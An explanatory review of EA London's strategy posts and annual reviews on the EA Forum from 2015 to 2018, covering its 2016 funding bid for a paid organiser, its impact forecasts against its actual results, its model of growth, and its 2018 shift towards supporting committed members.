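# EA London's annual reviews and strategy posts on the EA Forum

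## EA London and its 2016 bid for a paid organiser

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. According to the introductory essay *Effective altruism in depth*, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries apply its ideas, for instance when choosing a career or which charities to support. EA London was the movement's London group. Volunteers ran it at first, and in 2016 its supporters paid for a full-time organiser, which its founder believed no other city had tried. The organisers published their plans, forecasts and results on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site, where readers could challenge the figures.

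The London posts mention a few other organisations without explaining them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences and the EA Forum and supports local groups. According to CEA's *Our history*, it began in 2011 as an umbrella for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. Giving What We Can invites people to pledge publicly to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. *The 🔸10% Pledge* now lists 11,153 people who have done so, and EA London made new pledges its main countable outcome. 80,000 Hours gives research-based advice on high-impact careers.

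### The organisers and their record

Sources differ on when the group began. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism UK (formerly EA London)* gives March 2012 and names Sam Hilton as the founder. DavidNash and lynn (2019) also write in *Effective Altruism London Landscape* that Hilton started it in 2012, as a volunteer project with monthly socials and occasional talks. But Hilton's *Lessons from a full-time community builder. Part 1 of 4. Impact assessment* (2017) dates the first social to April 2013. These dates are hard to reconcile if the 2012 project consisted mainly of socials, though the difference matters little.

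Three organisers wrote most of EA London's reviews and strategy posts. Hilton, who posts on the Forum as "weeatquince", ran the group in his spare time while working as a policy adviser at the UK Treasury, then became its paid organiser in June 2016. When he returned to the civil service in late 2017, Holly Morgan and David Nash took over part-time, and in 2019 Nash became the group's only full-time employee.

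EA London's reviews and plans appeared irregularly. The earliest, *EA London Strategy Quarterly* (DavidNash, 2015), covers April to July 2015. *Effective Altruism London* (weeatquince, 2016) is the funding request from February 2016. Hilton planned a four-part account of the first paid year. The first two parts, an impact assessment and a set of general lessons, appeared in October 2017, and a strategic plan and funding proposal for 2018 followed at the end of that month. In August 2018 a Forum user named Kirsten posted attendance figures for men and women. Nash's lessons from 2018 came out in March 2019, the *Landscape* post in May and a new strategy in August. In December 2022 Nash announced that EA London was becoming EA UK.

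These posts cover a quarter, a paid year or a calendar year, and the organisers changed their measures over time, so the posts don't form a comparable annual series. The Charity Commission's *Effective Altruism UK* records that the group became a registered charity on 7 December 2016. Its trustees file formal yearly reports and accounts with the Commission.

### Why the group wanted a paid organiser

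The idea of paying an organiser came from the limits of volunteer work. In 2015 supporters had split the work among teams, each with its own leader. According to DavidNash, the workplace team never met because its leader had no time. The university team missed most of the deadlines for freshers' fairs, where student societies recruit. The same person kept having to organise events. Over the quarter, membership of the group's page on Meetup, an events website, rose from 271 to 423, but the number of active members rose only from 102 to 116.

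The group had already approached EA Ventures, a funding project that CEA was trialling. EA Ventures was not yet interested in a marketing campaign. It might pay for an overall London coordinator, but it wanted a more specific plan first.

Hilton's request of 5 February 2016 was such a plan, addressed to the whole community. By then EA London had 682 members on Meetup, 634 on Facebook and 299 email addresses, which weeatquince estimated to be about 1,000 different people. The group held around six events a month, up from two a year earlier, and most were socials that needed little organising. One large talk had sold 400 tickets and drawn about 330 people, and another had sold 150 and drawn about 110. A careers workshop run by 80,000 Hours had 79 sign-ups, and 21 of those people came. Hilton had spent roughly 200 hours and almost no money on all this over the year.

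EA London based its request on a theory of change (an account of how a group's activities lead to the results it wants). In this theory, people first become aware of the group, then some of them engage with it, and finally some of those change their behaviour.

| Stage | How it happens | How Hilton measured it | Estimate for the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Meetup, word of mouth, the wider movement | Numbers on Meetup, Facebook and the email list | 1,000+ contacts |
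| Engagement | Attending events, some online activity | Attendance, Facebook conversation | 600 attendees, 75 of them regular |
| Changed behaviour | Attending events, some personal support | Surveys of self-reported change, projects started | 25+ people |

All the value lies in the last row, which is also the least reliably measured. An organiser can count contacts and attendees, but Hilton had to ask people whether they now give more or give differently.

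The bid's first aim was to work out how to build an engaged community, so that other cities could copy whatever worked. The second was to support the people already in the group, and the third was to grow the movement in London. Hilton proposed to test online advertising, press coverage, workplace giving schemes, door-to-door contact and Meetup groups under different names, such as "Christians for doing good". He would record who came in by which route and how quickly they took up EA ideas, and publish the findings. London looked like a good place to try this because it had money and political power, an organiser could follow up any outreach in person, and a city of nine million would not soon run out of people to reach.

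On this view, the first paid year was worth funding partly for what it would teach, even if its direct results were modest. But the request includes no forecast of that learning, and its figures cover only contacts, attendance, pledges, careers and donations.

### Who would pay

Hilton asked for £20,000 to £30,000 for staff, at £10 an hour for himself, and £1,000 to £5,000 for events and marketing. A donor, Kit Harris, offered to match gifts up to £30,000 but wanted the project to go ahead only if the community thought it highly valuable. Supporters therefore had to promise at least £12,500 by 20 March to reach the £25,000 minimum with the match. Hilton put the chance of success at 65%. If the bid failed, he expected to take another job and spend an hour or two a week on the group, enough for perhaps a monthly social.

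CEA's outreach arm, Effective Altruism Outreach, had turned Hilton down. Kerry Vaughan, who replied on its behalf, wanted any paid movement builders to belong to the full Outreach team, which was short of management time and had not yet defined what a local builder would do. Vaughan added that he would need very high confidence in a person before hiring again, and did not yet have it. He still thought it "totally reasonable" for other people in the movement to fund EA London, and his team had plans for paid coordinators in large cities later. The refusal was mostly about Outreach's own capacity, but it left donors who mostly knew Hilton personally to judge his plan.

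### The case for growing slowly

Hilton ranked support above recruitment largely on the strength of Outreach's research into how movements grow. London supporters had also rejected a plan to reach as many people as possible at their latest strategy meeting. weeatquince listed five risks of growing too fast:

- Ossification: the movement loses key ideas, such as changing one's mind and cause neutrality (choosing a cause by the good it allows, without prior loyalty to any).
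- Misrepresentation: people join, or stay away, for the wrong reasons.
- Internal upheaval: popularity attracts individuals who are difficult to handle.
- Dilution: newcomers so outnumber experienced members that good conversations become rare.
- Lack of diversity: the group fills up with its typical members, and growth beyond them stalls.

These worries are plausible, but Hilton gave no example of a local group that had suffered from them. The *Effective Altruism Outreach Winter Fundraiser* raises similar worries but draws a bolder conclusion, arguing that conferences, the Forum and an introductory handbook could let the community grow "rapidly and safely". Hilton's own plan was not especially slow either, since it foresaw 1,500 to 2,500 new contacts in a year for a group that had about 1,000.

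### How Hilton estimated past impact

The figure of "25+" people in the table began with a survey at social events, which asked whether EA London's events had affected any of the respondent's behaviours, on a scale from 1 (no effect) to 4 (a big effect). Of the 21 regular attendees who answered, two chose 3 and four chose 4. Hilton counted all six (29%) as significant changes. He applied that share to the estimated number of regular attendees, about 75, and got 21.1 people. He raised this to 25 to allow for the careers workshop, where nine people had changed their career plans. The plus sign stands for people who came only once or twice, whom nobody had measured.

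The scaling-up assumes that the 21 resembled the other regulars. A survey at a social is more likely to include the people who come most often, and the group has probably affected them most. Even with a random sample, six out of 21 is compatible with a true share from about 14% to 50%, or roughly 10 to 37 people out of 75. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as an effect and how much of it to credit to EA London. Someone who had begun giving 10% and someone who had begun reading about charities could both answer 4. The workshop adjustment mixes two kinds of result, because the survey covered only changes people had already made, while the nine had changed their plans.

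The request's opening pitch, that 19% of attendees at a career workshop took the Giving What We Can pledge, is also based on small numbers. Of 79 people, 21 turned up, and four of those took the pledge.

### How he built the forecast

Hilton forecast 20 to 55 new pledges and 10 to 30 significant career changes for the year ahead. Both ranges were meant to be counterfactual, counting only results that would not have happened without the funding. He used two methods to estimate them.

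One was the experience of several people who had worked on EA London. Each estimated what more organiser time would achieve, and Hilton combined their estimates into a range of 80 to 135 significant behaviour changes, after subtracting the changes he expected without the extra time.

The other was a comparison with Giving What We Can, which had spent just over £500 per pledge, and 80,000 Hours, which had spent £1,667 per significant career change. Using a weighted average of the two, Hilton estimated that £30,000 would lead to about 45 changes. He expected pledges to come more easily, so he split the total into 30 pledges and 15 career changes. Because he trusted comparisons more than calculations from experience, he kept this result and only raised the top of each range towards the higher estimate.

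| | Pledges | Career changes | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| London's own estimates | | | 80–135 |
| Comparison, central figure | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Comparison, as a range | 20–40 | 10–20 | 30–60 |
| Published forecast | 20–55 | 10–30 | 30–85 |

The split does not quite fit the prices it was based on, since thirty pledges at £500 each and fifteen career changes at £1,667 each would cost about £40,000, a third more than the budget. A larger assumption is that a new organiser in one city would do as well from the start as two established organisations with national or global reach. The estimates from experience were not really a check on this assumption, because they came from people close to the group, whose evidence was data like the survey above.

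Hilton first put the cost of a pledge at £1,000, which a member of Giving What We Can's staff disputed in the replies. The staff member said that the organisation's 2015 budget divided by its number of new members gave £260, that its latest impact evaluation implied about £460, and that a recent round of personal letters had cost only £110 per new member. Hilton said his figure came from an older prospectus, acknowledged that he might have confused pounds with dollars, and revised the request. The £30,000 could buy anything from 30 to about 270 pledges, depending on which of these figures is used. The whole comparison also assumes that the spending brought in the new members, which, as another commenter pointed out, dividing a budget by their number does not show.

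Hilton also saw that a lower price increased what London might achieve, but made Giving What We Can a better use of the same money.

The request also included an estimate of over £120,000 for top charities within the year. Giving What We Can had reported $6 in donations for every $1 it spent. Hilton assumed that London would be about as effective and that two-thirds of its impact would come through pledges, so £30,000 of spending would produce two-thirds of £180,000, or £120,000. He called all these estimates highly tentative. The ones for pledges and career changes turned out too high, which he later blamed on his reliance on self-reported change.

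### The request's case against itself

weeatquince included a list of the best reasons not to give. London members would be biased towards their own group. The authors were biased too, and might want status or personal gain; Hilton's first estimate of the impact had been much higher than the later ones, which he offered as evidence that he overrated the project. Most social interventions fail, and the evidence for this one was weak. The impact estimates might be "poorly constructed speculative nonsense". A movement that spends money on its own growth could be going in circles, and if it did spend on itself, research might be a better use than outreach.

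Hilton's one piece of evidence against the charge of bias was that he and another London member had predicted the survey results in advance and had been too pessimistic. That is to their credit, but it only tested whether they could guess what people would say about themselves. It could not show whether the answers were true, and the forecast depended on the answers being true.

The precedents Hilton found were mixed. Student groups had spread EA ideas successfully, though working professionals have less time than students. The Humane League, an animal charity, placed staff in particular cities to promote vegan diets, but most similar charities did not. Humanist and secular organisations had reportedly found paid city organisers a poor use of time and money. These organisations were the closest comparison to his proposal, but the forecast did not account for their experience.

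The first replies on the Forum were mostly about Hilton. One commenter could not judge whether the project was worth funding but found it hard to imagine anyone more capable of doing the job. Hilton won enough support to start work in June 2016, with a budget of just over £30,000.

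## What the first paid year achieved, 2016–17

Sam Hilton's first year as EA London's paid organiser ran from 3 June 2016 to 7 June 2017. He reported on it in October 2017 in *Lessons from a full-time community builder. Part 1 of 4. Impact assessment*. The group held about 70 events, and 900 different people came. Attendance matched the forecast, but far fewer people than he had expected took the Giving What We Can pledge or made some other large change.

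### Where the time and money went

Hilton summarised his time as 80% on events, publicity and marketing, and 20% on helping other groups and projects. His detailed breakdown is more even. Events took 22%, and raising awareness through the newsletter, website, advertising and speaking took another 22%. He spent 16% on subgroups, the smaller London groups built around a profession, university, cause or faith, and 12% on strategy reviews. Measuring impact, running the charity and working with other EA organisations took 7% each. Experiments and campaigns together took 6%, and one-to-one support, Facebook groups and interns together took 1%. The 80% figure fits this breakdown only if nearly all the overheads count towards events.

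The 6% spent on experiments was low given that the original bid's first aim was to learn what worked. Hilton ran a buddy scheme, a pledge campaign and an experiment with humanists, but subgroups and impact measurement took more of his time than he had planned.

The group spent £19,510 of a budget of just over £30,000. Staff time cost £17,860, marketing £855, events £630 and overheads £165. The total rises to £34,800 with gifts in kind, such as books from CEA, and the £15,000 of salary that Hilton gave up. This total assumes he would have donated all of that salary. He left out volunteers' time because he couldn't tell how they would otherwise have spent it, how much it helped their careers, or where volunteering ended and ordinary membership began.

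### What EA London counted

Of the 900 people who came, 240 came more than once. EA London also gained 3,000 new contacts through its email list, Meetup and Facebook. It credited its events with 18 large changes in behaviour: 12 Giving What We Can pledges and six others of similar weight. It also reported 174 smaller but significant changes in behaviour or belief, including ten Giving What We Can trial pledges and 14 "impact-adjusted significant plan changes" from 80,000 Hours workshops. 80,000 Hours weights these career changes by how much good they should do, so the 174 is not strictly a count of people.

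Attendance figures came from incomplete event records. To measure changes in behaviour, EA London surveyed people and then questioned them about their answers. It counted a change only if it believed the person could show they had already made it, so a new career or donation plan did not qualify as a large change. This test was much stricter than the 2016 survey's, which relied on people's own ratings. Hilton still described the totals as calculated estimates.

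The count excludes student groups. Hilton knew of three pledges there, and he had helped arrange careers workshops for more than 250 students, with over 20 plan changes on 80,000 Hours' scale. The costs include his hours on student groups, so the totals somewhat understate what the money bought. But 12 pledges from 900 attendees is 1.3%, far below the 19% at one careers workshop that he cited at the start of his funding request.

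### Forecast and result

The forecast covered only what the funding would add. Hilton therefore subtracted what he thought volunteers could have achieved alone, which was a quarter of the new contacts and a third of everything else.

| | Forecast | Result | In range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contacts | 1,500–2,500 | 2,250 | Yes |
| Different attendees | 400–800 | 600 | Yes |
| Repeat attendees | 50–250 | 160 | Yes |
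| Pledges | 20–55 | 8 | No |
| All large changes, including pledges | 30–85 | 12 | No |

The attendance figures match the forecast a little less well than they seem to. Hilton had predicted 50 to 250 new *regular* attendees, and coming twice hardly makes someone a regular. He had also predicted new attendees, whereas the 600 include people who had come in earlier years. But the event records show 769 first-time attendees over a nearly identical twelve months, and two-thirds of that is about 510, which is still in range. His comparison also lists the 174 smaller changes, for which he had made no forecast, without subtracting the volunteers' third. Subtracting it would leave 116.

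Hilton blamed the shortfall in large changes on using self-reported change in his forecast. People had said on surveys that EA London's events had already changed their behaviour drastically, 8 out of 8, but when questioned they "failed to give clear evidence of such changes". This is probably the year's most useful finding, because it undermines any group's impact figures that rest on surveys alone.

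This can't be the whole explanation. The low end of the forecast, 20 pledges, was based only on the cost comparison with Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. Judging by the year's results, London could not win pledges as cheaply as they did.

Underspending explains some of the gap. The forecast assumed £30,000, and scaling it down to the £19,510 spent gives 13 to 36 pledges and 20 to 55 large changes, still well above the results. Bad luck is not a good explanation either. A count of 12 pledges in a year is compatible with an underlying rate of roughly 6 to 21, and subtracting the volunteers' third from even the highest rate leaves only 14.

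The stricter way of counting probably lowered the career figures most. The forecast had used costs from 80,000 Hours, whose measure covers changes of plan, but EA London counted the 14 plan changes from workshops among the smaller changes. If it had counted them as large, about nine would have remained after subtracting the third attributed to volunteers, close to the forecast minimum of ten career changes. Hilton added that, anecdotally, regular attendees who say they intend to change may well do so later.

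### What volunteers might have achieved

For the results in the table, EA London had to judge whether its events had led someone to pledge and whether volunteer-run events would have led the same person to pledge. Its answer to the second question was one third, based on the number and size of the events volunteers had run in previous years.

One third looks low compared with the group's own figures. According to the 2016 request, 600 people attended in the previous, volunteer-run year, and a third of 900 is 300. If volunteers could have attracted 600 again, the paid organiser added 300, which is below the forecast range. Hilton would have had much less time for the group if the bid had failed, though, so an unfunded 2016–17 would probably have been weaker than the year before. But EA London (2017), in its plan for 2018, acknowledged that a few hours' work a week might produce most of a local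 group's value, for instance through monthly socials that keep donors motivated. If that is right, volunteers would have achieved well over a third.

The growth in attendance is decent evidence that paid time helped. Monthly attendance averaged about 90 between June and September 2016 and about 190 in the same months of 2017, when the group was still paying for staff time. The regular social grew from about 25 people to about 50. In 2018, the Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN), which supports EA groups around the world, reported that London's socials had averaged around five people every other month in 2014, compared with slightly more than 50 at the end of 2017. LEAN argued that this showed London's size was not inevitable, but warned against crediting the paid organiser with all the growth. Together with Hilton's figures, LEAN's suggest that the socials grew about fivefold under volunteers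 and then doubled once the group had a paid organiser.

Attendance grew, but Hilton found no evidence that behaviour change or the engagement of newcomers was speeding up. He thought the data might be too noisy and incomplete to show it if it were.

LEAN's survey of 98 groups in mid-2017 allows a rough comparison. LEAN asked organisers how many pledges their groups had secured that people would not otherwise have taken. The median was three and the great majority of answers fell between 1 and 11, but two groups reported 40 and 75. London's 12 is well above the median, though London also has far more people to reach. The answers were organisers' own estimates, and LEAN called the data speculative.

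LEAN did not name the groups, but it noted that the largest one ranked first for pledges and that EA London dominated most of its measures. The 75 may therefore have been EA London's own answer. Even if it covered every year since the group began, it would be hard to reconcile with a checked count of 12 for the year with a full-time organiser. David Moss, who helped analyse the survey, is very likely the EA London trustee of the same name, so LEAN was probably not entirely independent of the group.

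Hilton also argued that funding made the group less likely to collapse. This is plausible, since when LEAN asked organisers whether their group would continue after they left, 30 of the 89 who answered thought it unlikely.

### The cost of a large change

EA London estimated that it had spent about $2,000 for each pledge or equivalent change, compared with roughly $1,000 at other EA movement-building organisations. Its spending of £19,510, divided by 12 large changes, comes to about £1,630 each, or roughly $2,000 at the exchange rates of the time. Including gifts and forgone wages raises the total to £34,800, or £2,900 per change. Both figures are sensitive to the assumption about volunteers.

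| Share volunteers would have achieved | Large changes due to funding | Cost of each, money spent | Cost of each, with gifts and forgone wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | £1,080 | £1,930 |
| One third (Hilton's assumption) | 12 | £1,630 | £2,900 |
| Half | 9 | £2,170 | £3,870 |
| Two-thirds | 6 | £3,250 | £5,800 |

Even if one third is exactly right, the numbers are so small that chance alone could put the direct cost anywhere between about £1,000 and £2,700. The $1,000 benchmark is no more certain, because Hilton based it on conversations with people who worked at the other organisations. The data can support little beyond his conclusion that London was "in the same order of magnitude" but somewhat less effective.

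One commenter, whom Hilton addressed as Rob, said that $2,000 per pledge could still be a good buy, because a pledger would only need to give 10% of their income for an extra year or so to cover it. On that view, funding EA London raised more for the Against Malaria Foundation than donating to the charity directly. Rob also thought that being half as cost-effective as CEA would be "pretty good" as long as CEA did not need the money. However, he had heard of pledges costing only a few hundred dollars three years earlier.

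EA London's plan for 2018 valued 13 future pledges at about £55,000 for top charities, or £4,200 each. At that rate, the year's 12 large changes were worth about £51,000, more than either version of the cost but less than half the £120,000 Hilton had forecast. Giving What We Can's evaluation for 2023–24 put the value higher, estimating that each pledge generates about $15,000 for effective charities that they would not otherwise have received. But that estimate concerns people who pledged years later, and Giving What We Can and a local group can easily both take credit for the same pledge.

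Rob's main advice was to worry less about money and more about what the staff could have done instead. Hilton replied that the staff had given up little. He might otherwise have stayed in government, where he doubted he would have had much impact, and he had since returned to the civil service on a promotion. He wasn't sure that funders would have backed him in any other EA project. David Nash was moving into the kind of work he wanted, and other people had given little time. Hilton's reply was more confident than the assessment, where he wrote that some of the group's helpers and advisers might have done significant good elsewhere, and that Holly Morgan, the group's proposed next organiser, might have something more useful to do.

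Rob also expected the long-term effect on the people involved to matter more than the 12 pledge-equivalents, and Hilton agreed. The assessment gives several examples. One past attendee used contacts from EA London events to help set up a parliamentary group on future generations, and EA London introduced a climate scientist to a wealthy entrepreneur who was looking for a next project. Others had gone to work for CEA or for Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give. Three people who had first got involved in earlier years took on bigger roles in the movement, though Hilton thought one of them would probably have found EA anyway. These examples make it plausible that a one-year count misses a lot, but nobody tried to estimate how often such things happen or how many would have happened without the group. Hilton admitted to having "no good evidence or stories" on whether the group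 kept people committed to EA.

Another commenter asked what evidence supported the sequence from awareness to engagement to changed behaviour. Hilton answered that he had borrowed it from the marketing funnel and had no specific evidence that it suited community building.

### Which events brought newcomers back

EA London recorded how many first-time attendees came to another event within 50 days. The figures cover August 2016 to July 2017.

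| First event | Events held | Newcomers | Returned within 50 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 23 | 263 | 48 | 18% |
| Workshop | 14 | 156 | 19 | 12% |
| Career networking | 10 | 106 | 8 | 8% |
| Talk | 16 | 221 | 15 | 7% |
| Other | 11 | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| All | 74 | 769 | 101 | 13% |

Nearly half of the newcomers who returned had first come to a social. The difference in return rates between socials and talks is too large to be chance, though the difference between socials and workshops could be. The "other" events had by far the highest return rate, but only 23 newcomers came to them.

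This doesn't prove that socials made people return. Someone who goes alone to a pub to meet effective altruists probably already wants to join a group, whereas someone at a talk may only want to hear the speaker, so they would return at different rates even if the events had no effect. The 50-day limit also favours socials, because a monthly schedule guarantees another social within that time, while a person who enjoyed a talk might wait longer for the next one that appealed. EA London knew that its attendance data missed some returns, which would skew the comparison if it missed more after some types of event than others.

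Repeat attendance was also not what the group was funded to achieve. Hilton could not link particular changes in behaviour to particular events, because people often take time to act. A workshop that brought back fewer people might still have led to more pledges or career changes.

### The verdict on paid city organisers

Hilton called the year's conclusions "rather weak". He saw a reasonable case for funding EA London again, mainly because one year is a short trial and the group planned to change its approach. But he also asked why anyone should fund a group that seemed less effective than the alternatives and had less room to grow than organisations that recruit on a mass scale. He thought the answer depended on what else donors could fund, and that good opportunities in movement building were limited. The London community decided to seek money for another year.

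Hilton made no strong recommendation on whether other cities should hire full-time organisers. He wrote that anyone who funded them should expect less rigorous numbers than from mass marketing, but more insight into the individuals affected.

His more modest advice to CEA and LEAN was to keep giving local groups small sums for books and occasional events, study why people stay in or leave the movement, and put graduating students in touch with groups in their new cities. He also wanted them to take over more of the administration that every group repeats, including data, newsletters, websites and impact measurement. In *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (February 2018), CEA went well beyond small sums, offering local organisers $5,000 to $100,000. It expected to favour groups moving from volunteers to full-time paid staff, though London's results were at best neutral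 evidence for that change.

Hilton was more confident about outreach to particular professions. He cited Founders Pledge, as well as a similar project that had reached top poker players and a new network for British civil servants that EA London had helped to found. He based his view on his ideas about how communities grow and on a review of London's subgroups. The year's headline figures measured what happened at EA London's own events, so they were not a test of this preference.

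## The turn to supporting committed members, 2017–18

In October 2017, after a year in which paid outreach had filled events but led to few pledges, EA London decided to spend less time looking for new people and more time helping those already committed to EA. The same month, Sam Hilton published general lessons from his almost seven years of community building, including a model of when outreach to a particular group is worthwhile.

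### Hilton's model of growth

Hilton thought that a community does good mainly by spreading EA ideas, keeping people from drifting away and connecting its members with one another. He wrote a detailed formula only for the first of these:

*growth impact = access × (propensity × offer) × (impact potential × offer)*

Access is how well organisers can reach and talk to a group. It depends mostly on existing contacts, and high-status people are harder to reach. Propensity is roughly the share of the group who would take up EA ideas, because they are altruistic, care about effectiveness and can still change their plans. The offer is whatever EA has that would help the group do more good, such as research on careers or charities. Impact potential is what the group could contribute, mainly through wealth, influence, skill or free time.

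The offer counts twice because it affects both how many people get involved and how much good they do afterwards. Taken literally, the formula means that doubling the offer would quadruple the impact, while doubling access would only double it. Hilton did not put numbers on any of the factors, though he thought organisers could. He argued that they should work out what EA can do for a group before approaching it. He admitted that he had sometimes forgotten this and assumed other people would find EA useful because he did. He thought EA had little to offer people who were well into their careers, wanted systemic change or were already experts in global poverty.

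Propensity and offer together suggested how to approach each group:

| | Low propensity | High propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Developed offer | Signal interest and work with keen individuals (finance staff) | Start with senior people and let them spread the message (civil servants), or reach many people at once (students) |
| No clear offer | Reconsider, and do research to develop an offer | Develop an offer together with a small group (Quakers) |

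Hilton's best example of a good offer making the difference was civil servants. He had access to them because he had worked in government, and he thought they had the inclination and the power to do good. But he struggled at first. The official in charge of £13 billion of overseas aid was interested in EA but didn't see how to apply it at work. Hilton then worked with 80,000 Hours on research into how civil servants could use their careers to have an impact. EA London had also helped to found a civil service network, the High Impact Policy Engine (HIPE). Once HIPE had the beginnings of a useful offer, it approached one of the country's most senior civil servants, who agreed to pass its message down through the service. Hilton reported that the research led some people to change their career plans, but he didn't say how many.

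Finance staff have plenty of money to give, and EA has well-developed advice on giving, but Hilton rated their propensity as low. EA London worked hard to promote effective giving at one large finance company and found very little interest. He guessed that most people there judged their worth by how much they earned. One wealthy senior employee did take the Giving What We Can pledge, so a group with low propensity can still be worth some effort. Hilton wanted to try less prestigious trading firms next.

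London's own EA finance group did better. Kit Harris, the donor who had offered to match gifts in 2016, ran its events. The organisers began by listing EA members who already worked in finance, so the first events had a core of engaged people and were good enough for members to bring colleagues. The events attracted wealthy financiers who would not have gone to an ordinary EA event.

The model would fit almost any cases, including these, because Hilton judged propensity partly from how people had responded. A failed attempt could always count as evidence that the group had little interest in EA. To test the model, he would have had to score several groups before approaching them.

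Hilton's separate test for new subgroups was whether people who choose causes by the good they can do might plausibly choose the subgroup's cause. He therefore favoured groups on justice, climate change and systemic change but strongly opposed one on effective arts charities. Several people had told him that justice and equality were part of their ethics, and he had found very little EA writing for them. He started a working group to decide where someone with those values should give £1,000, which introduced new people to EA ideas.

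### Gatekeeping, momentum and a missing sequel

Hilton advised organisers to consider limiting who could attend some events. Mild limits included turning away a disruptive person or advertising only to existing members. Stricter ones included asking people to write 150 words about their aims, admitting only civil servants, or inviting each guest personally. He argued that restrictions need not reduce attendance, because people are more likely to come to an event they expect to be relevant to them. His evidence was the first finance event, which drew about as many people as an average public social. But EA London had also put more effort into advertising it, so its turnout is weak evidence that restrictions don't reduce attendance.

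He also warned that communities decay by default, because people come while something is new and then gradually stop. Eighteen people came to the first dinner at his flat, but after he made it fortnightly, attendance fell to 15, then 12, then about 10. His remedies were a steady supply of new people and ideas, subgroups that long-term members could join, and friendships between members. The need for new people complicates the case for turning away from outreach, because recruiting helps keep existing members interested.

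Hilton called much of this armchair theorising. In September 2018 he added a note to the post saying he was no longer convinced that the model was more useful than any other conceivable model. He still thought most of the advice was good. That is reasonable, since the advice on gatekeeping and momentum comes from particular cases and doesn't rely on the formula, though the table of strategies depends on it much more.

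The third part of his account was supposed to give specific advice on running a large local group, including advertising, follow-up, pledge drives, event design and measurement. When a reader asked about it, EA London replied that it was still coming but unlikely to be finished that year. The series still lists it as pending, and it seems never to have appeared. This is a loss, because such lessons had been the first aim of the 2016 bid.

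### The plan for 2018

Holly Morgan, Hilton and David Nash published the new plan on 28 October 2017, after discussing a draft with 26 members at an open meeting. EA London would spend 80–90% of its effort on developing its ability to help committed people start and lead high-impact careers and groups. The organisers believed EA's main bottleneck was getting talented people to work on the most important problems. They thought face-to-face contact could motivate people better than online advice, and many of the first year's success stories had come from introducing people to each other.

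EA London expected to do less tabling at fairs, give fewer introductory talks and do less publicity. It also expected to ask attendees less often whether they had changed their behaviour. That question had produced the first year's most informative result, so the new focus somewhat weakened its measurement. Case studies would now be the main evidence of impact.

The budget was £32,945, of which 88% was for two part-time staff. Nash, as community director, would work three days a week to increase attendance at focused events, which were meant to help committed people do more good in a particular area, such as software development or personal productivity. Morgan was intended to work four days a week as strategy director, subject to an open competition for the post. The strategy director would support the most promising careers and groups, review the plans and assess impact.

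Nash's core metric was repeat attendances, the total number of attendances minus the number of different people who came. If 100 people attend 250 times in total, there are 150 repeat attendances. The organisers reasoned that someone who comes back has probably found the last event valuable. They also counted one-to-one meetings and events run by other people, if EA London had caused the attendance.

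They set these targets for 2018:

- 390 repeat attendances at focused events
- 10 new groups or high-impact projects
- 110 impact-adjusted significant plan changes
- 13 Giving What We Can pledges, counted within the 110

Hilton based these estimates on the first year's results, adjusted largely by his own intuition and Morgan's estimates. The target for plan changes was ambitious, since the group had counted only 14 from 80,000 Hours workshops in 2016–17. That figure left out changes from other sources, however. The pledge target was one more than the first year's total, even though the group planned to put less effort into getting people to donate.

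The plan included a long list of reasons not to fund it. Some applied to any local group, such as the difficulty of demonstrating its impact, and others were specific to this plan. Helping people start groups that might influence others does good less directly than asking them to donate, so its effects are harder to know. If a few people do most of the good, perhaps EA London should have supported only the most dedicated or accomplished. Side projects might distract young professionals from more valuable careers. EA London might also learn more by pursuing a single metric, or by listening to people outside the EA movement, which was young and fairly uniform.

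The most serious worry was the distance from impact, because the plan did little to address it. Someone can enjoy meetings and keep coming back without doing any more good. Even so, when asked about its appeal to donors, EA London called it "completely successful" and said the group had funding for the rest of 2018.

### What the 2018 attendance figures showed

*A case study for animal-focused local EA movement building* (Harris, 2019) gives EA London's attendance figures for 2018. The results were mixed compared with the plan's 80% ranges, which the organisers expected to contain the actual figure four times out of five.

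| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total attendances | 1,300–2,600 | 1,430 |
| Different people | 600–1,100 | 604 |
| Repeat attendances, all events | 700–1,500 | 826 |
| People who came more than once | 150–390 | 114 |

Two of the three results within range are near the bottom, and the number of people who returned is below range. In 2016–17, 900 people came and 240 returned. A fall in the total was predictable once the group did less outreach, but the plan was meant to serve the kind of people who return. Incomplete records might explain some of the fall.

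The figures also show a weakness in the core metric. If they are consistent with one another, the 114 people who returned came to about eight events each. Repeat attendances could therefore stay within the forecast because a small core came very often, even if far fewer people than expected came back. The counts cover every kind of event, so they don't show whether the group reached 390 repeat attendances at focused events. EA London published an impact report for 2018, but the passages a Forum commenter quoted from it are about diversity, not the targets.

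Nash later gave examples of what the group's connections had led to that year. Some people had given more or moved to a different cause, and others had heard about jobs or received advice on careers in software, finance and research. The plan had promised such cases as its main evidence, but without numbers they can't be compared with the target of 110 plan changes.

Nash (2019), in *EA London Community Building Lessons Learnt*, questioned the emphasis on attendance because the people most able to do good or help other members are often busy with their jobs, so a group that tries to maximise attendance may miss them. EA London also stopped using Meetup, because Nash thought people mostly joined it to find hobbies or friends and that Meetup gave a worse impression of EA. By 2019 the group was no longer trying to increase attendance.

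Harris ran Effective Animal Altruism London, a subgroup that worked mostly independently. It accounted for roughly 320 of the people who came to events in 2018. From a survey of 28 of its more engaged members, Harris estimated that two years of work had caused about 1.5 impact-adjusted plan changes, at about £6,400 each, compared with £470 at 80,000 Hours. Nearly all of the cost was the estimated value of the organisers' time. Harris's costing was stricter than Hilton's, which had left out volunteers' time.

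### The London weekend and the EA Hotel retreats

A weekend in London for people who already knew about EA provided better evidence for putting people in touch with one another. Thirty people took part, not counting the four organisers, and 25 filled in a feedback form. *A lesson from an EA weekend in London* (saulius, 2018) reported that respondents rated half-hour conversations in assigned pairs as the most useful activity. The organisers had tried to match people who had something in common but didn't know each other well, and gave them optional questions to start with.

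The one-to-ones averaged 6.8 out of 10, ahead of a careers session at 5.9. The organisers had changed the explanation of the scale just before people filled in the form, which led some to score everything low. saulius therefore adjusted each person's ratings to fit how valuable they had found the weekend overall. The one-to-ones still came first, at 7.3 against 6.6. Feedback from a retreat for group leaders had also favoured one-to-ones.

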